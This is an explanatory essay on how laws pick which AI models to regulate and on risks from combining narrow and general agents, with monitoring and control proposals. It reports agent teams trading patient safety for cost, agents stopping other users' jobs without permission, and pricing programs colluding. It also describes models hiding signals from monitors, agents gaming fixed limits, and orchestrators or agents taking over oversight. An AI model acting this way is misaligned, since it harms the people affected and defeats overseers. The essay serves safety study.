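SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Even the largest version of ESM3 used only about 1/93 of the computation required to meet this threshold. ESM3 probably fails the generality test as well, because its developers didn't design it for generality of output. Its data could still be called broad, since it includes a huge variety of proteins.

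The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a frontier model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The same help from a smaller model or a protein model would not count, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models.

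California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap in the law's opening findings. They wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. An earlier version also covered foundation models below the computation threshold, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The yearly review can recommend new definitions, but its purpose is to keep the law focused on foundation models at the frontier, so it seems unlikely to extend the law to protein models.

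According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 covered any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It had no test for generality, so a future protein model trained with a hundred times ESM3's computation could have qualified. In March 2026 the state replaced this definition with California's, which would probably exclude such a model however large it became.

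New York also dropped a rule that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation to produce it cost more than $5 million. The original law could therefore have covered a distilled domain model whose own training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The new law probably would not cover it. This may be a serious omission, because distillation can pass on a lot of skill.

The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI. The exemption makes little difference to today's biology models, which are outside the law anyway, but it would matter if the state lowered the threshold, because universities build many of these models.

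Both states count computation from the original training as well as from later fine-tuning. A lab that makes a domain model from its own frontier model therefore can't restart the count at zero, though it might argue that the new model is no longer designed for generality. The law is less clear about a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used", which suggests the hospital would not qualify. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

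The state laws may also cover some specialist branches made from frontier models. Large frontier developers must send state officials a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. These assessments could include a specialist branch if the branch still counts as a foundation model. The summaries are exempt from public disclosure, so independent testers would not learn about the branch from them.

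### Federal policy and biological models

When New York amended its law in March 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier models, and the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without setting its own requirements, even large general models could lose the oversight states now provide.

An earlier federal rule did apply to biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table compares this rule with the current ones for two versions of ESM3.

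| Rule | Operations | Other condition | Largest ESM3 | Open 1.4-billion-parameter ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose | 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | Fails on language | Fails on both |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Already general-purpose | Fails on both | Fails on both |
| California, and New York from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Foundation model | Fails on computation, probably also on generality | The same |
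| US executive order, revoked | 10²³ | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Covered | Fails on computation |

### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

Wang and colleagues argue that governments should regulate uses and their effects instead of technical features of models. A general model might be used for hiring, children's stories and coding, which raise different concerns. A rule based on model size applies to all three but can't deal properly with any of them. Regulating uses would also apply the same requirements to a domain model and a general model used for the same job.

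This works well for a company that openly uses a model to screen job applicants, but badly for ESM3, because someone planning an attack won't declare the purpose or complete a risk assessment. Wang and colleagues partly address this by recommending that regulation cover the whole chain of events leading to harm, including points outside the AI system. For biology, that could mean requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. These checks would apply whichever model someone used, but they would need DNA suppliers everywhere to take part.

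Governments could instead regulate a developer as a whole. SB 53 does some of this by making the largest companies explain how they manage risk across their frontier models, including the risk from using them internally. A fuller version would cover everything a qualifying company built, so the company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting one general model into many narrow ones. This approach would fit well if a few labs trained many specialized models.

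But the law would miss a company like EvolutionaryScale unless its size threshold were very low. The survey by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found biological tools in 76 countries, and a threshold low enough to cover most of their makers would also burden thousands of harmless small developers. Regulating developers therefore works better when specialized models are built inside big labs than when the capability is spread among many organizations.

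Separate thresholds for each field would deal more directly with biology. The 2023 order would have covered the largest ESM3 model but missed the open one, whose training took about a fifteenth of the required computation. Lowering the threshold to 10²¹ operations would cover the open model, but it would also bring in many more models, and small tools can be risky too. The order's threshold for biology also applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it would not cover a model trained on the same protein data mixed into a much larger collection of ordinary text. Mixed training is often the better technical choice, so developers might avoid the rule without meaning to. Officials would also have to decide in advance which fields were dangerous enough to need their own thresholds.

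A capability trigger would apply to any model that could do something dangerous, however it was trained. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews several arguments for moving toward such triggers. A developer can stay below a computation threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing one. It can also use more computation when the model is running, for example by having it try a problem many times. Ansari concludes that computation thresholds are still useful as a first check but aren't enough on their own.

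Under a capability trigger, whether the law covered ESM3 would depend on how much the model helps someone design a dangerous protein, which is the right criterion. But somebody would have to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Computation can serve as the first check for general models, but for biology tools a better one would be a short list of worrying functions, such as predicting how a virus could escape immunity. RAND used a similar approach to choose which biology tools to assess. A law could require developers to test tools with those functions before release. Small developers would need help with testing, and regulators would have to update the list as new kinds of tool appeared.

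## Risks that appear when narrow systems are combined

If data scarcity led to many narrow models, each could do harm in fewer ways than a general model because it would have fewer skills. But people can connect narrow models, and the combined system may have abilities that none of its parts has alone. It may also fail in ways that no test of a single part would reveal.

### Why narrow systems might be safer

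*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed version of the argument for narrow systems. Drexler expected AI to develop as "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources. He argued that together they could do anything a single general agent could, including developing new services, so nobody would have a strong practical reason to build the general agent.

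Drexler thought narrow AI services would be easier to control because a system can't use or pass on information that was in neither its training nor its inputs. It would also lack skills far from its task, so a vision system wouldn't be able to prove theorems. Competition favours systems that work quickly and cheaply, which discourages unrelated abilities. Drexler wrote that well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers could also test each component separately and use independent systems to check one another.

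The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how to split the work between one service that understood the ideas and another that wrote essays. He also expected that services needing similar skills would be cheaper to run as one system.

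Ngo's objection has held up well for language. General models have taken over much of the work that specialized language models used to do, and developers now merge their specialized models. Drexler's argument about missing skills still applies to GraphCast, but not to models derived from a general model, which keep many of its other skills.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent it while developers continue to build other kinds of AI. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that AI can bring great benefits if it remains a human tool. Under this approach, a highly intelligent protein model would be acceptable because it is neither general nor autonomous.

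The main objection is that people want agents, which carry out tasks, more than tools, which only give advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that a person who must approve every step eventually becomes the bottleneck. If that person accounts for a share h of the total time and the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

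If the person accounts for half the time a process takes, an AI that works ten times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.8 times, and no improvement to the AI can more than double the process's speed. A company can escape that limit only by removing the person or having them check less. Branwen also argues that agents give better answers, because a system that can choose what to look up, which tools to use and how long to work will usually learn more than one that can't. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that labs already make their models more agent-like because customers want it.

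This argument is about autonomy, and an agent could in principle be both autonomous and narrow, like a program that trades one type of bond. But an assistant that arranges a trip or runs a laboratory needs many skills, so a developer must either build a broad model or connect an agent to narrow ones. In the second case, Aguirre's three properties could be spread over several products, with autonomy in the agent, intelligence in the specialist models and generality only in the combined system.

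Microsoft has made a commercial case for narrow systems. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced a plan for "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that surpass people at particular problems but have limited scope and autonomy. His main example was medical diagnosis, where Microsoft's MAI-DxO had solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, against about 20 percent for physicians working without colleagues or reference books. But MAI-DxO is software that directs a general language model to play several doctors, and its best results came with OpenAI's o3, which is not limited to medicine.

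### Whether developers can build narrowness in

Developers can try to limit a general model by leaving dangerous material out of its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

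The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. General programming skill probably explains most of the remaining improvement, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same understanding whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. The test may also understate the effect of the removal, since both versions scored near the maximum and could differ more on harder tasks.

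Removal works better when the danger lies in particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about the subject, even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in a prompt, so a search tool could restore some of what filtering had removed. A developer who tests the filtered model alone may therefore overestimate how limited the finished product is.

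### How connected systems regain breadth

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the extreme case "patchwork AGI". They suggest that AGI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally capable. Each agent would do what it does best and pass the rest to others. They call this kind of AGI a "state of affairs", so there may be no single product that could be identified as AGI.

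Their example is a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone:

| Agent | Task | What the agent's developer might see |
|---|---|---|
| A, the orchestrator | Divides up the work and writes the report | The request, the plan and the results |
| B | Finds market news and company filings | A few searches |
| C | Extracts revenue and profit from the filings | Some documents |
| D | Runs code to analyse trends | A table of numbers |

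The agents need a common way to exchange requests. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol lets a model find and use outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers pass tasks to one another. Without such standards, a programmer would have to write a separate connection for each pair of products. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much for general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

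Suppose B, C, D and the writing step each succeed 80 percent of the time. If all four must succeed and their failures are independent, the group produces a good report about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Each agent would score zero alone because it lacks the other skills. A tester who gave each agent the full task would therefore miss the group's ability to write financial reports.

A better orchestrator can improve the group without any change to the other agents. If it reliably notices failed steps and retries each one once, each step succeeds 96 percent of the time and the group's success rate rises to 85 percent. Adding a missing skill helps even more, because the group's success rate is zero until every necessary skill is present. This is one way to understand why Tomašev and colleagues think general capability could emerge suddenly as well as gradually.

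In the example, A's operator can see nearly everything. But if that operator is an ordinary company running a downloaded model, A's developer sees nothing. B might also pass part of its search to another agent without telling A. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could form without an orchestrator, if agents found and paid one another directly. People could also do narrow jobs for a system that sets the goals and coordinates the work.

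The same division of work can help people with bad intentions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites research showing that people can combine two individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither does reliably alone.

A full patchwork is more likely if single models stay limited. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that took a person more than three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so fewer tasks require a network. Combining agents can also make results worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a study in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. But it also notes that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous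 problem about the motion of fluids.

In the near future, systems that combine general and narrow models are more likely than systems made entirely of narrow ones. In the Virtual Lab, GPT-4o did the planning, and narrow protein models supplied skills it lacked. In such a system, one capable general model is enough to make many specialized tools easier to use, including for people who could not have operated them on their own.

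### When a team overlooks a danger

Combining agents can also make their behavior less safe, even when nobody intends harm. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each of eight programmers. They tested five Claude models, but all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, they had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

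The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which alone would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient. With an average of $1,000 per patient, the program could treat at most 14 people and would miss at least half the cases. The share of cases caught therefore showed how the agents had weighed safety against cost.

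Teams usually gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught about 16 fewer of the 28 patient cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Agents in teams did all three less often, because they mostly kept to their own parts of the job.

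To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers calculated the difference in safety scores between configurations, then recalculated it while holding those three behaviors constant. The single agent's lead over the ordinary team fell from 24.1 to 3.9 points, so the behaviors statistically accounted for (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1, or 84 percent, of it. They did the same for several changes to the team:

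| Configuration | Gain in cases caught over the ordinary team | Share accounted for by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Written safety requirements | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One programmer made safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 31.8 points | 62% |

These numbers are averages over all five models, and the gain from group chat could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead was allowed to change any part of the program. The written requirements seem to have worked differently, by making every agent more cautious.

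The explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the same behaviors explained the gap much less clearly. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave on another.

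### When agents serve different people

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each worked for a different person but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, they compared a team with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible result:

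| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, the agents had to agree on a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. Nine of the scenarios in this setting involved safety. In one, for example, a person had to eat early because of a medication schedule.

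The failures had different causes. In the computing budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. When arranging meals and trips, the user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the request arrived before the order was placed only 47 to 67 percent of the time.

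Using several agents does not have to produce poor results, but each problem needed its own remedy. For meals and trips, the researchers repeated failed runs with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when repeated without it. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 percent, above the coordinator's.

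The coordinator also received everyone's requests directly, an advantage that had nothing to do with being a single agent. But missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In the clinic scenarios where facts arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 agent handling the case had every relevant fact in 57 percent of the cases it missed.

### Whether specialists would behave the same way

Neither study tested a team of true specialists. Srinivasan and colleagues gave nine agents different jobs, but all had the same underlying abilities. Paliskara and colleagues also compared teams model by model. The results show that dividing up work or loyalties can cause harm, but they don't show that combining different skills creates dangerous new ones.

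Some of the problems may arise because the agents are similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two options. When all nine chose the first, only about six could finish their tasks. Giving each Gemini agent a different number raised the average number that finished from 5.0 to 7.3, while giving all nine the same number raised it only to 5.5. Anthropic's Haiku agents all chose the first option regardless. Specialists built on different base models might spread across the options more naturally than specialists derived from the same one.

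Specialized models might be better at detecting one another's errors but worse at judging the consequences. A chemistry model and a scheduling model could each do its job correctly but lack the knowledge to recognize a dangerous plan. A model like AlphaFold, which only predicts structures, can't check a plan's safety at all, so the orchestrator or a person has to do it.

Pricing programs provide better evidence about truly narrow systems. In a 2020 study cited by Tomašev and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues simulated markets in which simple programs learned to set prices. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating.

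Suppose two firms each use a program to decide how much to sell. They have no costs, and the market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. If each program chooses the quantity that earns its firm the most, given what the other sells, each firm sells about 33 units at a price of about 33 and earns about 1,110. If both hold back to 25 units, the price rises to 50 and each firm earns 1,250. Customers then pay about 50% more per unit, but testing either program alone would not reveal a problem.

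*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of change as "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that seem well behaved separately settle into harmful cooperation. The paper proposes software that defines what each agent may do, monitors it, and rewards or penalizes it while it is running. The proposal is theoretical, but it would place checks on the interactions between agents, where the harm occurs.

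### Watching the orchestrator

The orchestrator is the most useful part of a combined system to test because it often handles the whole task. Testers could connect it to the specialist models it will use in deployment and give it realistic tasks, including ones it should refuse. This would be far less work than testing every possible pair of models, since most pairs will never be connected.

Drexler suggested monitoring which services a system calls. A system that organizes food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, so a request to a service that makes poisons would be a clear warning. An overseer could notice this without understanding how any of the models work. The method is weaker when a harmful plan uses the same services as an ordinary one.

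The orchestrator could become a danger too. Ngo thought that a system able to combine services for any task would need broad knowledge and long-term planning, the abilities Drexler had hoped not to combine in one system. The orchestrator could also use the other services to pursue a goal of its own. Limiting its permissions would help, but a safety lead needs enough authority to correct problems anywhere in the system. Developers could give a separate agent the power to stop work but not to start it.

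This approach does little for systems without a central orchestrator. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents belonging to different people may have no team lead when they meet in a shared workspace. A person can also run an open-weight orchestrator privately, and each company providing a specialist model would still see only its own part of the work.

### Keeping records of calls

Records could show how a harmful result came about. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a permanent digital identity tied to its legal owner, and a log of its prompts, tool calls and decisions. To make tampering visible, each entry would include a fingerprint of the one before it:

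hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record and H is a function that turns any input into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. Changing an old record changes its code, which then no longer matches the later entries. The mismatch reveals the change, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written or that an agent recorded everything it did.

The logs would also contain sensitive material, which might include a patient's medical history or what a drug company is developing. As a compromise, companies could keep the contents and share only which agents contacted each other, when and how often. Investigators could ask for the contents after an incident. But with only these limited records, no one could tell a harmless chemistry question from a dangerous one.

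Automatic monitoring would produce many false alarms. Suppose agents make a billion calls a day, of which 100 are part of something harmful. A monitor that catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise about a million alarms a day, of which only about one in 10,000 would be real. Monitoring whole chains of calls instead of single ones should help, but chains often span companies that have no agreement to share logs.

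Agents may also send messages that a monitor can't understand. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which models hid signals inside ordinary text. This possibility weakens an otherwise good argument by Tomašev and colleagues, who suggest that a group of agents might be easier to govern than one powerful model because its interactions happen in the open. The argument holds only if overseers can get the messages and understand them.

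### Testing deployed systems

The most direct evidence would come from testing the complete product, with its real tools, permissions and instructions. Results vary a lot between runs, so testers need to repeat each test. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most configurations about 30 times and reported results near the bottom of the range as well as the average, which is sensible when rare failures matter most.

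Such testing is expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Running each scenario 20 times would take 68 billion tokens and, at an assumed average price of $1 per million, cost $68,000 for one model and one way of organizing the team. A company could afford this for an important product, but most academic researchers could not. The results might also become outdated when any component changes.

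Tomašev and colleagues propose starting in a controlled market, where agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways and people approve important actions. If a group of agents proposed 100,000 important actions a day and each took two minutes to check, reviewing them all would require more than 400 people working eight hours a day. Reviewers under that pressure would probably approve most actions without much thought.

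Automatic limits could slow or stop agents when their activity rises suddenly, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Agents might learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some limits secret and changing them. They also suggest that agents doing risky work put down a deposit that they would lose if they caused harm. If overseers catch only one offence in ten, the deposit must be about ten times what an agent's owner could gain from an offence, which many small firms couldn't afford. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, so customers will avoid them unless a certificate or a legal requirement makes the safety worth paying for.

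Whoever runs the controlled market would have a great deal of power over it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take over the monitoring system. Several independent overseers would reduce this risk, but each would need access to the same sensitive records.

### Sharing incidents and measuring the group

Companies could learn from one another's failures if they shared reports. Sharing is particularly important for connected systems, because each company may know only part of what happened. Paliskara and colleagues cite a Reuters report from September 2026 that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring. The incident had not been public until then. A faster reporting system could give trusted investigators the details immediately and publish a shorter account once the weakness was fixed. Companies would still have reasons to stay silent,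 including lawsuits and embarrassment.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest ways to recognize a patchwork AGI as it develops. The clearest sign would be a group that routinely solves many kinds of task that no member can solve alone. If a group solves 80 of 100 varied tasks, and its members working separately solve 45 of those 80 between them and no others, the remaining 35 measure what the combination adds. Comparing the group only with its best member, which might solve 30, would overstate the effect, because a simple system that sent each task to the right member would solve 45.

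This measurement requires knowing which agents belong to the group and having access to all of them. Overseers could therefore look first for what Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores", small clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of work over a long period. Many of these clusters would be harmless, such as a payroll service and the accounting agents that use it every day. A sudden rise in the difficulty or variety of tasks a cluster completes would be a better reason to investigate than heavy traffic alone.
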